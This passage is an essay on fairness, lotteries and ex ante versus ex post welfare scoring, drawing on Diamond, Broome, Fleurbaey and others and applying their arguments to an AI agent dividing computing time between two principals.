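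### Welfare functions that favour the coin

Epstein and Segal found such a substitute. They keep Harsanyi's assumption that individuals maximise expected utility, along with a strong form of the Pareto principle and a technical continuity condition. In place of independence they assume two things about any pair of options that the agent ranks equally:

- *Mixture symmetry*: the agent doesn't mind which option gets which side of a biased coin. A 30 per cent chance of the first option and a 70 per cent chance of the second is as good as the reverse.
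- *Randomisation preference*: if someone prefers the first option and someone else prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.

They prove that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. The function must also increase with each principal's expected utility and assign a higher value to an even mixture of two different but equally good pairs of expected utilities than to either pair.

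The simplest example is the product of the principals' expected values. If principal 1 gets the hour with probability p, these are p and 1 − p, so the score is p(1 − p). The score is 0 if the agent gives the hour to either principal outright and 0.25 if it tosses a fair coin. It is about 0.22 whether the coin has a one-third or a two-thirds chance of favouring principal 1, as mixture symmetry requires.

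The reason for the quadratic form is geometric. As the agent shifts probability from one option to another, the pair of expected utilities moves along a straight line, and a quadratic function's score along that line follows a parabola. If the two options have equal scores, the parabola is symmetric about the 50–50 lottery between them.

The minimum also favours a fair coin over A, but it isn't quadratic and breaks mixture symmetry in other cases. Suppose one option gives the principals (1, 0.2) and another gives (0.2, 0.6). Both have a minimum of 0.2, so the agent is indifferent between them. A three-quarters chance of the first and a one-quarter chance of the second gives expected utilities of (0.8, 0.3), while the reverse gives (0.4, 0.5). The ex ante scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent prefers the second lottery, whereas mixture symmetry requires it to be indifferent.

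For two principals whom the agent treats alike, Epstein and Segal's main family of functions is

W = k(u1² + u2²) + 2·u1·u2, with k at least 0 and less than 1,

where u1 and u2 are expected utilities. When k is 0, W ranks options as the product does. As k approaches 1, W approaches the square of the sum, which ranks them as the sum does. Epstein and Segal show that this W amounts to taking the square of the average expected utility and subtracting a penalty for its variance across people. The coin toss scores (1 + k)/2 and giving the hour to principal 1 scores k, so the coin wins for every permitted k. The shortened runs (S) score 0.32(1 + k), which is higher than k only when k is below about 0.47. An agent can therefore prefer a fair coin to an outright gift without being willing to give up much total utility for an equal result.

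Like the minimum, these functions require more than comparable differences in utility. Adding 1 to all of principal 1's utilities changes no differences, but it makes the product rank B above the coin toss. In interpreting this family, Epstein and Segal assume that everyone's utilities share a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another.

The symmetry principle could be extended from two options to three. An agent who ranks three options equally would then not mind swapping the probabilities of any two while the third keeps its own. If the third option is identical to the second, swapping the probabilities of the first two changes the total chance of the first option. Every mixture of the two distinct options must then be equally good, so the coin toss loses its advantage. Epstein and Segal reject the three-option principle because the extra option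 destroys the symmetry between the other two. This is defensible, but someone who finds the three-option principle just as natural as the two-option one has a reason to return to Harsanyi's view.

The theorem shows that an agent can consistently combine randomisation preference with the Pareto principle, and that adding mixture symmetry leaves few possible welfare functions. It gives no independent reason to think the coin toss fair, because randomisation preference already assumes that the toss is better.

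Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, derive a coin toss without comparing the strength of different people's preferences. They model what a planner chooses instead of how it ranks lotteries. In their version of the Pareto principle, if every person would choose one option more often than another, the planner must do so too. The planner then in effect draws one person at random and does what that person would choose, a rule known as random dictatorship. If each patient is equally likely to be drawn, each gets the kidney half the time, and the paper presents this as what Diamond wanted. But the planner randomises because the rule requires it, not because it judges a coin toss better than giving the kidney to one patient outright. Their Pareto condition also doesn't require that each person be equally likely to be drawn.

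### When is the coin better?

The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson asked which combinations of attitudes to risk and inequality support Diamond's judgement. Their answer compares two quantities. The *certainty equivalent*, c, is the sure amount that is as good for a person as their chance in the coin toss. The *equality equivalent*, e, is the amount that, if given to everybody, would be as good overall as giving the whole prize to one person. If both people have the same c, the coin is better exactly when e is less than c.

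The proof begins with each person's chance in the coin toss, which is as good for them as c. By ex ante Pareto, the toss is therefore as good overall as giving both people c. By definition, the outright gift is as good as giving both people e. Since giving both people more is better, the toss is better than the gift if c is greater than e, worse if c is smaller, and equally good if c and e are equal.

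Suppose the prize is $100 and both people are risk-neutral about money, so c is $50. A planner that dislikes inequality might judge giving $100 to one person to be only as good as giving each of them $30, so e is $30 and the coin is better. If instead the two people dislike risk and the planner is neutral about inequality in money, c is less than $50 and e is exactly $50, so the planner should avoid the coin. When the two people have different certainty equivalents, the coin is better if e is below both of them and worse if e is above both. If e is between them, the answer depends on how the planner trades one person's prospects against the other's.

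If the individuals and the planner all use expected utility, the result is always a tie. Suppose, for instance, that each person's utility is the square root of their money. A half chance of $100 is then worth 5 units of utility, the same as a sure $25. A planner who adds utilities values an outright gift of $100 to one person at 10 units, the same as $25 each, so c and e are both $25.

Some philosophers, notably Lara Buchak, replace expected utility with *rank-dependent* utility, which lets people dislike risk for its own sake. The value of a gamble is the value of its worst result plus the possible improvement on that result, where the improvement is multiplied by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. If that function is the square, a half chance of a kidney is worth a quarter of a kidney. Two half chances are then worth half a kidney, so a planner who adds up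 these values should avoid the lottery, because it makes both patients bear a risk. The planner would favour the lottery only if they were more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk, and the theory gives no reason to expect that.

Buchak's own argument for equality gives the coin no advantage. It tells a planner who doesn't know people's attitudes to risk to assume the most cautious reasonable one, but the planner would use the same caution to value each patient's chance as to judge the inequality between them. Other versions of the theory, meant to describe how people actually choose, give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones, so they could favour a lottery among three patients but not between two. No version can apply to the planner's own ranking, because the theory satisfies state dominance, which forces a tie.

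Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which a chance is itself a good. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that a chance of something can reasonably be worth more than the thing's value multiplied by the probability. Suppose a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients, and a half chance of it is worth 0.6. Tossing a coin then creates 1.2 units of value and giving the kidney outright creates only 1, so even a planner who just adds up value should toss the coin.

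The evidence for such values comes from a preference that the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that is half red than from an urn of unknown composition. In a simplified version, the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or to have no red at all. A person who values a half chance of winning at 0.6 values the half-red urn at 0.6 and the unknown urn at 0.5, the average of 1 and 0.

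This explains the coin without special assumptions about the planner, but it has less welcome results. If the first part of a chance matters more to one patient than to the other, the planner may create more value with a biased coin. A planner who adds up people's value could therefore give better odds to bolder people. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this but note that planners usually lack the information to act on it, and that doing so would reward people for becoming less cautious. They also hold that a chance is good for someone whether or not that person wants it, which will be hard to believe for someone who sees no value in having almost received a kidney.

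An AI agent can't use this explanation if it measures utility in the usual way. In the computing case, we set the scale so that a half chance of a full run is worth 0.5 to each principal. Tossing the coin can then be better only if the agent's welfare function penalises inequality in expected utilities, as the quadratic functions do.

### Fair chances and fair results

A preference for equal chances can conflict with another idea of fairness, that people should fare well or badly together. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, study this conflict using fair coins and two people, "me" and "you".

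Suppose I would rather have $8 and leave you $5 than have $7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin. On heads I get $1,000 and you get nothing, and on tails I choose between the same two divisions. I might now choose $7 each, because you would get nothing on heads. Independence rules out this change, since the heads result is the same whichever division I choose. Fudenberg and Levine prove that independence rules out even this weak concern for your chances, and a matching concern for my own. They point out that five leading models of fairness in experimental economics fail in the same way if one extends them to gambles by taking expected utility.

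Their third theorem concerns people who prefer J, in which both do well or both do badly, to F, in which one does well and the other badly. Suppose that my ranking of gambles over my own results doesn't depend on which results you get, as long as yours stay fixed. Suppose also that it makes no difference which result we attach to heads and which to tails. Then I can't prefer J to F without contradiction:

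1. Fix your results so that you win on heads and lose on tails. If I prefer J to F, I must prefer winning on heads to winning on tails, because that makes our fortunes match.
2. Now fix your results the other way round, so that you lose on heads and win on tails. I must still prefer winning on heads, although our fortunes are now opposite.
3. So I prefer F to J, which contradicts my original preference.

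The ex ante formula W(E[u1], E[u2]) meets both of the theorem's conditions, so it can never favour J. Using expected income instead of expected utility has the same drawback.

Fudenberg and Levine suggest taking a weighted average of the ex post and ex ante scores. If we use the minimum and give the ex post score a weight of 0.1, J scores 0.5, F scores 0.45, S scores 0.4 and A scores 0. The average ranks J above F and F above A, whereas the ex ante score alone ties J with F and the ex post score alone ties F with A.

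The combination satisfies more intuitions but has the weaknesses of both its components. It violates independence because it prefers F to A. It also violates the Pareto principle. When the weight is above 0.2, the agent ranks the shortened runs above the coin toss, although both principals prefer the toss. Even at a weight of 0.1, it would prefer J to a slightly improved coin toss that gave each principal an expected 0.51, since that toss would score about 0.46. A designer who wants both kinds of fairness has to decide how often the agent may overrule all of its principals.

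### Claims and chances

The formal repairs show how an agent can prefer the coin, but they don't explain what makes it fair, or when. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) took up that question and argued that a utilitarian approach to it is inadequate. The account he developed rests on *claims*. A claim is a reason for someone to have a good that amounts to a duty owed to that person, unlike a reason such as the benefit to everybody else. For Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

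This standard is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as holding that when claims are equal, fairness is perfect if everyone gets the same amount, even if they get very little "or indeed none at all". If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only equal result is that neither gets it, which would waste the kidney. Broome proposes a lottery instead. He treats a chance of the kidney as a sort of partial satisfaction of a patient's claim, and equal chances as a substitute for equal results.

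On this account, the reason to toss a coin is that patient 2 has a claim, which an outright gift to patient 1 ignores. This reason holds whether or not either patient enjoys having a chance. But if the agent can run two shortened jobs, it can satisfy both principals' claims equally, and Broome's principle favours that over giving them equal chances. The only case for the coin over the shortened runs is that it gives each principal a higher expected benefit, 0.5 rather than 0.4. An agent that cares about both fairness and total benefit has to weigh one against the other.

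Critics have questioned both parts of the account. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, sees problems with making fairness purely relative and with denying that it requires anyone's claim to be met. If leaving a kidney unused is perfectly fair, fairness seems disconnected from the reason people had claims to the kidney. It is also unclear that a chance satisfies a claim at all, because the patient who loses the toss goes without a kidney, just like one who was never considered.

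Another defence of lotteries avoids this difficulty by appealing to impartiality. When claims are equal, there is no good reason to choose one person over the other, so any reason that tips the decision must be a bad one. A lottery keeps such reasons out. The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries on this ground. Epstein and Segal cite a similar argument from the trial of Holmes, a sailor who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method could "guard against partiality and oppression". Segal makes the point by asking what else we would use to allocate kidneys. Age, children and contribution to society all seem relevant, but it is hard to say how a parent should rank against a young adult, or an economics professor against anyone else.

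A procedure can give people equal expectations without being impartial, as one of Broome's examples shows. Suppose an official will give a good to whichever of two people turns out, after research, to have less Jewish ancestry. Nobody yet knows who that is, and each person is equally likely to win. Their expected utilities are the same as in a coin toss, so an ex ante welfare function gives the two procedures the same score, even though the official's is plainly discriminatory. Maximising the product of expected utilities therefore doesn't stop an agent from allocating by a bad criterion whose result it can't yet predict.

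This matters for an AI agent that reads two requests and decides which deserves the hour. Even if it estimated beforehand that the two principals' chances were exactly even, it might favour the one with better English or a more impressive job title. A draw that the agent can't influence would prevent this. If the same two principals compete every night, taking turns would also prevent it, and would guarantee each of them half of the hours, which a draw does only on average. The impartiality argument therefore supports a coin toss most strongly in one-off decisions.

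### Unequal claims

If claims are unequal, Broome's principle leads to a *weighted lottery*. A patient whose claim is twice as strong as the other's should have twice the chance, two-thirds against one-third. A planner who maximises total utility would instead give the kidney to the patient who would gain more, leaving the other with no chance, however small the difference in gain.

Critics object that it is almost impossible to work out the right odds. For example, it is hard to say whether a principal with a deadline tomorrow has two or three times as strong a claim to the hour as one with a deadline next week. They add that Broome's account rules out methods that might settle the matter, and conclude that fairness can't require proportional chances. Defenders reply that this shows only that we may not know what fairness requires. That reply protects the theory, but it is less help to an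 agent that has to set the odds.

If a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equally strong claims, Broome's account also implies that the fairest procedure is a coin toss between the two groups, because it gives everyone an even chance. Most people would save the five instead. Someone who accepts Broome's account can agree, since fairness is only one consideration and saving five lives may outweigh it. The same reply applies to the objection that a weighted lottery might give the kidney to the patient who needs it less. In both cases, an agent has to consider more than the strength of the claims.

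Quadratic functions can also produce weighted lotteries, but the odds depend on the principals' stakes and how much the designer dislikes inequality, rather than on the principals' claims. Suppose a full run is worth 2 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2. The product still favours a fair coin, because doubling one side's utility doubles every score. With k at two-sevenths, the best lottery gives principal 1 a two-thirds chance, which happens to match Broome's odds if the claims are also two to one. Once k reaches a half, the agent gives principal 1 the hour outright. Stakes can differ from claims, since principal 2 may have paid for the hour and still gain less from it.

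### Putting the unfairness in the outcome

Broome thought that Diamond's example doesn't undermine expected utility, because the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because nobody gave you a chance, just as getting a good honestly is different from getting it by fraud. If the planner records this difference, the outcomes on tails are no longer equally good, because the coin toss gives patient 2 the kidney fairly, while under the outright gift patient 1 gets it and patient 2 is treated unfairly. The coin toss is then at least as good on heads and on tails, so state dominance favours it.

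The repair also works with a plain sum. If unfair treatment lowers principal 2's utility by 0.1, giving the hour to principal 1 outright produces (1, −0.1), which totals 0.9, while the coin toss still totals 1. Because the loss is part of principal 2's own utility, the agent doesn't need the separate bonus for equality that Harsanyi's theorem excludes. Some economists treat the loss as part of people's preferences. In a model by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, which Segal describes, self-interest and a sense of justice together explain each person's choices.

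The standard complaint is that redescribing outcomes makes expected utility theory empty. If we can rewrite outcomes whenever a preference breaks an axiom, no preference will ever break one. Someone who prefers tea to coffee on heads and coffee to tea on tails could claim that "tea after heads" is a different drink from "tea after tails". Broome responds by allowing a distinction between outcomes only if it could be rational to care about it. He can then count unfairness as part of an outcome without also counting which side of the coin came before the tea. This gives the theory content again, but the content depends on a prior judgement about what is worth caring about, and Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about that judgement.

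The richer descriptions also create a technical problem, because they rule out some of the gambles that the axioms are supposed to rank. The proof of an expected-utility theorem has to combine outcomes freely, including assigning one outcome to every state. But "patient 1 wins a fair draw against patient 2" can't be the outcome whichever way the coin lands, because then there would have been no fair draw.

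For an AI agent, the repair requires its utility function to cover how it reached a result as well as the result itself. A log entry showing only that principal 1's job ran isn't enough, because it would be the same whether or not the agent tossed a coin. The designer also has to decide how bad unfairness is and who counts as having suffered it. If the agent may invent further distinctions, it can redescribe any inconsistent pair of choices as consistent, so its overseers can no longer use the axioms to check it. They could still do so if the agent were limited to a fixed list of procedural facts, agreed in advance.

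### Principals have claims, but speed and cost don't

Diamond, Broome and their critics were writing about people. Applying their arguments to AI agents is an inference, and it is much stronger when the agent serves two principals than when it serves two objectives of one principal.

Two researchers who share an agent on equal terms plausibly have equal claims to its service, and a coin toss respects both claims even on nights when principal 2 loses.

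Suppose that one researcher wants a job done both quickly and cheaply. The agent can run it on an expensive fast machine, which gives speed a utility of 1 and cost a utility of 0, or on a cheap slow one, which does the opposite. These utilities are the same as for A and B. But the agent owes nothing to speed or to cost, so fairness gives it no reason to toss a coin. It will still toss one if its designer has told it to maximise the product of expected utilities.

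Hedging may be another reason to mix. It works when the researcher has many jobs and cares about the monthly totals, since running half of them on each machine gives a moderate bill and a moderate average delay. But the agent can get the same averages by alternating between the machines, without risking an unlucky run of coin tosses. For a single job, a coin toss isn't a hedge, because the researcher ends up with one extreme or the other. A true compromise would require something like the shortened runs.

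Another is uncertainty about the right weights. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the researcher cares only about speed or only about cost, and thinks each equally likely. Both machines have an expected value of 0.5, and so does any mixture of them, so an agent that maximises expected value gains nothing from tossing a coin. It might gain from trying both machines at random on different jobs and seeing which results the researcher prefers. It might also want to limit its worst-case *regret*, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have done. Choosing either machine outright could lead to a regret of 1, whereas the coin toss has an expected regret of 0.5 whichever the researcher cares about, and the shortened run has a regret of 0.6. This is a reason to randomise, but only if the agent judges itself by its expected regret before the toss. Afterwards, it may still have made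 the worst possible choice. If it can ask the researcher which matters more, that is better than any of these options.

Unpredictability can also justify a random choice, if someone would exploit an agent they could predict. A supplier who knows that the agent always picks the fast machine under a deadline can raise its price just before a deadline. Here the benefit comes from how other people respond, and the best odds depend on what they stand to gain, so there is no reason to assume a fair coin is best.

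The arguments about claims apply again when the objectives reflect different people's interests, as when one department pays for the machines and another waits for the results. A trade-off between helping a user and avoiding harm to strangers is similar, except that the strangers' claim not to be harmed may be far stronger than the user's claim to be helped. If so, tossing a fair coin would be unfair to the strangers.

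## Scoring finished outcomes and then averaging

Ex ante scoring can lead an agent to approve a policy while knowing it will dislike the result, as with the coin toss for the computing hour (F). Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than before. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless, despite being certain to deplore the outcome.

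*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) describes a case in which two people have utilities of (40, 60) in one state of the world and (80, 20) in another, and the states are equally likely. A policy changes these to (20, 80) and (90, 10). In both states it takes from the poorer person and gives to the richer, but it narrows the gap between their expected utilities, from 60 and 40 to 55 and 45. An agent that dislikes inequality would adopt this policy if it evaluates ex ante and reject it if it evaluates ex post.

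### Replacing each outcome by an equal one

In Fleurbaey's version of ex post scoring, the agent first finds each possible outcome's *equal-equivalent*, which is the level of utility that would be just as good overall as that outcome if both principals had it. The agent then averages the equal-equivalents, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

The more the designer dislikes inequality, the lower the equal-equivalent of an unequal outcome. If the designer adds utilities, (1, 0) is as good as 0.5 each. If the designer adds the square roots of utilities, it is as good as 0.25 each, because two square roots of 0.25 also add up to 1. If the designer counts only the lowest utility, it is as good as 0 each.

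| Option | Adding utilities | Adding square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The outside cluster (J) and the shortened runs (S) each have the same score in every column, because neither ever leaves the principals unequal. The agent prefers S to the coin toss whenever the agent's equal-equivalent for (1, 0) is below 0.4.

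Averaging the welfare function directly, without this conversion, can go wrong even where there is no inequality. With the sum of square roots, J averages 1 and S about 1.26, so the agent would choose S, although both principals expect more from J and J always gives them equal outcomes. The product has the opposite problem of favoring gambles too much. J scores 0.5 and a certain 0.6 each scores only 0.36, so the agent would gamble even though both principals would prefer the certain outcome. Converting to equal levels removes both distortions. The minimum needs no conversion, since the minimum of two equal numbers is that number.

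Fleurbaey derives the method from state dominance and two mild Pareto conditions, one for choices without risk and one for risks that the principals share equally. Dominance implies that replacing each outcome of F with its equal-equivalent doesn't change the value of F. Both principals then face the same prospect, as they do under J. They are like a single person taking a risk, so the agent should follow their expected utility. The averaging comes from the principals' own attitude to risk, and Fleurbaey doesn't have to assume that the agent maximises an expectation.

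### What a fully informed judge would say

Ex post scoring still ties the coin toss with giving the hour to principal 1 outright, which is Diamond's complaint. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, replies by moving from the outright gift to the coin toss in steps that each seem to change nothing:

1. Ann gets a prize and Bob doesn't. An impartial evaluator would think it just as good if Bob got it.
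2. A device with a name written on it picks the winner. Whichever name the evaluator reads, the situation is as good as before.
3. The device has a name on it, but nobody can read it. The evaluator would have reached the same judgement after reading either name, so being unable to read it shouldn't matter.
4. A coin replaces the device. Given exactly how someone will throw it, the coin can only land one way, so it too carries a name that nobody can read.

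Fleurbaey adds that a truly random mechanism makes no practical difference, because one person will still win, the other will still lose, and nobody knows which. He also imagines an evaluator who knows that Ann will win while Ann and Bob both believe that a coin will decide. The evaluator should rely on its own knowledge, not their mistaken belief that each has a 50 per cent chance. With a real coin, the evaluator is missing only the identity of the winner, which an impartial evaluator doesn't need. A fully informed judge would rank F and A equally, and since the agent can work this out without the judge's information, it should also rank them equally.

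The argument applies only when the agent already knows the pattern of results. Under J, it can't tell whether a fully informed judge would see (1, 1) or (0, 0), so it has to rely on the probabilities.

Someone who sides with Diamond will object to step 3 because it uses a story to restate state dominance, the principle Diamond rejected. But they still need to explain what the coin contributes besides ignorance of the winner. Fleurbaey accepts one answer, which is that a coin toss would have been better if Ann gets the prize because she is the niece of the king's butler. He sees no reason to toss again, though, if she gets it because she won an earlier toss.

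### Fair chances inside an ex post score

Fleurbaey doesn't think such a widespread concern for fair chances can be pure illusion, and he offers two ways to include it. One, which he takes from the economists Deschamps and Gevers, treats a person's prospects as part of how well their life goes. Suppose a tenth of the evening's value to a principal depends on the utility they expected beforehand, and nine-tenths on what they get. If the agent scores each outcome by the lower of the two principals' values, A still scores 0, because principal 2 gets no run and had no chance of one. In F, the loser of the coin toss had an even chance, which is worth 0.05, so F scores 0.05. J gives both principals 0.95 or both 0.05, an average of 0.5. The agent now ranks J above F and F above A without violating state dominance.

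On this account, the toss is valuable only if the principals know about it. Deschamps and Gevers point out that a coin toss would lose its value if the prize just arrived in the mail. An agent that draws lots without telling the principals would therefore gain nothing, unless its designer counts the hope they would have had if they had known. The account also favours delaying the draw so that both principals can hope for longer. Fleurbaey doesn't find this implication absurd.

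His other suggestion draws on the impartiality argument for lotteries. If the butler's niece kept winning, her repeated wins would show up in the final distribution, so the impartial process would get a better ex post score. This works only if the agent scores a long enough run of decisions together.

### The unanimous preferences that still count

Fleurbaey gives up ex ante Pareto but keeps a restricted version, which he calls Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. If two options leave the principals equal in every outcome, and every principal expects more from one of them, that option is better. So the agent has to prefer J to S.

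He shows that the agent can also respect the principals' expectations when neither option puts one principal ahead in some outcomes and behind in others. If the agent also treats the principals alike and its ranking has no sudden jumps, it must score each outcome by a weighted sum of the lower and higher utilities, with fixed weights. With weights of 0.7 on the lower and 0.3 on the higher, the coin toss scores 0.3 and loses to the shortened runs. The toss wins if the weight on the worse-off principal is below 0.6. The stronger condition on expectations does not apply to the toss, because heads puts principal 1 ahead and tails puts principal 2 ahead.

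Fleurbaey would ignore a unanimous preference for the toss because the principals hold it only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one would want the toss and the other the shortened runs. He would give priority to the informed preference of whoever will be worse off. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises the related doubt that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. For instance, Principal 1 expects 0.5 from the toss, but "whoever loses the toss" can expect nothing.

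The appeal to information is weaker than it looks. The principals aren't mistaken about anything, since they know the odds and that one of them will lose. The agent also relies on equally uninformed preferences when it chooses J. The cases differ in that the agent can foresee the inequality under F, but this is a reason to overrule the principals only if inequality matters enough.

### What both principals give up

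An agent that uses the minimum picks S over F, so each principal expects 0.4 instead of 0.5. It would even prefer a certain 0.01 each to the coin toss, which would reduce what each principal expects by 98 per cent. Adding square roots instead limits the loss, because the agent then prefers the toss to any certain level below 0.25 each.

Adler and Sanchirico prove that the conflict cannot be entirely removed by any continuous welfare function W that ranks a more equal division of the same total higher. The coin toss and a certain 0.5 each both give a total of 1 in every outcome, but the certain option is more equal, so it scores higher ex post. If each principal's certain utility is reduced by a small enough amount, the certain option still scores higher, but both principals have higher expected utility from the toss. For larger groups, the proof uses a lottery in which every arrangement of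 the utilities among the members is equally likely.

Adler and Sanchirico accept this result. They argue that the conflict arises because each individual considers only their own well-being, whereas the planner also considers how well-being is distributed. They see no reason why an impartial view should give way to a collection of self-interested ones. They also point out that the planner never chooses an option that turns out worse for everyone. In their example, one policy gives 900 units to either Janet or John, with equal chances, and the other gives each of them 400. Whoever wins the 900 would have done worse under the equal policy, and the other person would have done better. Their main positive argument is that social choice, like individual choice, should satisfy the *sure-thing principle*, by which a state in which two options do equally well shouldn't affect the choice between them.

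Their explanation fits people who haven't thought about each other. If two researchers talk it over and tell the agent they still want the toss, accepting that one of them will lose, the agent can no longer say they overlooked the distribution. Overruling them then looks more like paternalism than impartiality.

Some of the loss also depends on what counts as a finished outcome. If the same hour is available on two nights, taking turns gives each principal a total of 1, while two nights of shortened runs give each 0.8. An agent that scores both nights together will therefore let them take turns. It chooses the shortened runs only if it scores each night separately, as some training methods do with each episode.

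A less obvious drawback, which Fleurbaey treats as a serious challenge to his own method, is that the agent may forbid a gamble that raises one principal's expected utility and doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose principal 2 has a fixed utility of 0.5, and principal 1 can have either a certain 0.5 or an even chance of 1 or 0.1, which has an expected utility of 0.55. If the agent scores each outcome by the minimum utility, the gamble averages 0.3 and the certain option scores 0.5, so the agent forbids the gamble. If principal 2 had a fixed utility of 1 instead, the gamble would average 0.55 and the agent would allow it. The decision therefore depends on the utility of a principal it doesn't affect. Fleurbaey proves that an agent that satisfies dominance and always allows such gambles must use a weighted sum.

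He replies that it isn't strange to worry about someone falling below everybody else, and that we can judge a risk regrettable without preventing it when the realistic alternatives are worse. This reply may satisfy a government setting policy for whole generations, but it would probably be less convincing to a researcher whose assistant vetoes a private gamble because of a colleague's results.

### The dispute among prioritarians

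*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarians, they don't care how people compare with one another. They usually represent this by applying a function such as the square root to each person's utility and adding up the results. *Ex ante prioritarianism* applies the function to expected utilities, which gives the coin toss about 1.41 and the shortened runs 1.26. *Ex post prioritarianism* applies it to the utilities in each outcome and then averages across outcomes, which gives the coin toss 1 and the shortened runs 1.26.

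The ex ante version respects the principals' shared preference for the toss but violates state dominance, and Johan Gustafsson has argued that it violates even ex ante Pareto when choices come in sequence. The ex post version satisfies dominance but has the fault noted above for unconverted square roots, even with only one person. A single principal offered either a certain 0.4 or an even chance of 1 or 0 prefers the gamble. Ex post prioritarianism scores the gamble at 0.5 and the certain option at 0.63, so it recommends the option that is worse for that principal.

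McCarthy (2008), in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, finds this implication so implausible that he doesn't think the view can seriously compete with utilitarianism. He also doubts that it was ever a genuine alternative. His doubt makes sense if gambles set the scale of utility, because averaging the square roots of utilities could then simply be utilitarianism with a different measure of how well off people are.

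Adler and Sanchirico discuss the same case as a "Robinson Crusoe" economy. They suggest that some readers may accept the extra caution as justified paternalism when many people are involved, and that others can use fixed weights for the worse-off and better-off. With one person, a rule using such weights reduces to ordinary expected utility.

*Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) analyses a harder case for prioritarians, devised by the philosopher Toby Ord. One option gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, with equal chances, so each expects 52. The other gives them 36 and 49 for certain. If the ex post score is the sum of the two people's square roots, averaged over the possible outcomes, the gamble scores 12 and the certain option scores 13. Ex post prioritarianism therefore favours the certain option, even though it is worse for both people in expectation and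 less equal. This violates a principle Alexandrie calls *Risky Non-Antiegalitarianism*. Under that principle, one option is better than another if everyone expects more from it and it guarantees equality, with the same expectation for all, while the other guarantees inequality and gives people different expectations.

Prioritarians can satisfy this principle by adopting Fleurbaey's conversion. The gamble's equal-equivalents are 4 and 100, which average 52, and the certain option's is 42.25. Alexandrie proves that the conversion always satisfies the principle. For a prioritarian, the equal-equivalent of an unequal outcome is below its average utility, while that of an equal outcome is the same as its average. The new score ranks certain outcomes as before, and it is still the expected value of a function of outcomes. Alexandrie suspects that many writers overlooked this approach because they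 assumed that expected utility theory requires averaging the prioritarian sum itself.

But a prioritarian who makes this move has to give up *Anteriority*, the principle that two options are equally good if they give each person the same chances of each level of utility. Anteriority makes J and F equally good, and any prioritarian who ranks lotteries by the value of their possible outcomes must also rank F and A equally. If utilities are scored by their square roots, a certain (0.49, 0.48) is better than A, so it would have to be better than J as well, even though J always leaves the two principals equal and gives each of them a higher expected utility.

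McCarthy's *The Priority View* includes Anteriority in its definition of prioritarianism, along with a principle that requires extra caution about equal risks. On that definition, Fleurbaey's score isn't prioritarian. Alexandrie answers that Derek Parfit, who introduced the view, was concerned with distribution between people and didn't discuss risk. Whichever definition is right, an agent's designer must still choose whether the agent looks at each principal's prospects separately or takes account of any correlation between their outcomes.

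### When both principals lose together

Ex ante scores can't reflect that kind of correlation. In *The Pareto Principle of Optimal Inequality*, Bommier and Zuber (2009) describe identical people who each have to choose a risk that affects nobody else. A planner who respects ex ante Pareto must choose for them as they would choose for themselves, whether one lottery determines everyone's outcome or each person has a separate one. Ex post prioritarianism doesn't reflect correlation either, because it adds up a separate term for each person. An ex post score can reflect correlation only if the value of one principal's result depends on the other's.

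Three options that give each principal an even chance of losing show what is at stake:

| Option | Nobody loses | One loses | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides who loses (F) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both win or both lose (J) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes prefers J, then the separate coins, then F. Fleurbaey applies this ranking to hazards that threaten two people. Under his score, the highest priority is preventing a hazard that is sure to kill exactly one of them if it strikes, and the lowest is preventing one that would kill both or neither.

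Many people feel the opposite. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called their attitude *catastrophe avoidance*, a preference for a certain small loss over a small chance of a large one when the expected number of deaths is the same. He also showed that it conflicts with spreading risk fairly. In the table, the row for F also describes a policy that makes principal 2 lose for certain. Someone who wants to share the risk will prefer separate coins to that policy. But moving from separate coins to J changes the probability of each number of losses by the same amount as moving from that policy to separate coins. An agent that averages a score for the number of losses and approves of the move to separate coins must therefore also approve of the move to J.

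Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe avoidance is largely an illusion. A 1/*n* chance that *n* people all gain $10 would be fairer than giving $10 to one of them for certain, and he sees no reason to judge losses differently. He allows two exceptions. Someone might want above all to limit the number of people who suffer a very large loss. And a disaster that kills everybody also prevents their descendants from existing, so the harm grows faster than the number of deaths.

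The same questions arise when two principals decide whether to share an AI agent. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the files it manages. With one shared agent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both principals lose everything. With two agents that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one principal loses everything rises to almost 2 per cent. Each principal has an expected utility of 0.99 in both cases, so ex ante scoring ranks them equally. Ex post scoring by the worse-off principal's utility favours the shared agent. Two copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so giving each principal a copy might not make the failures much more independent.

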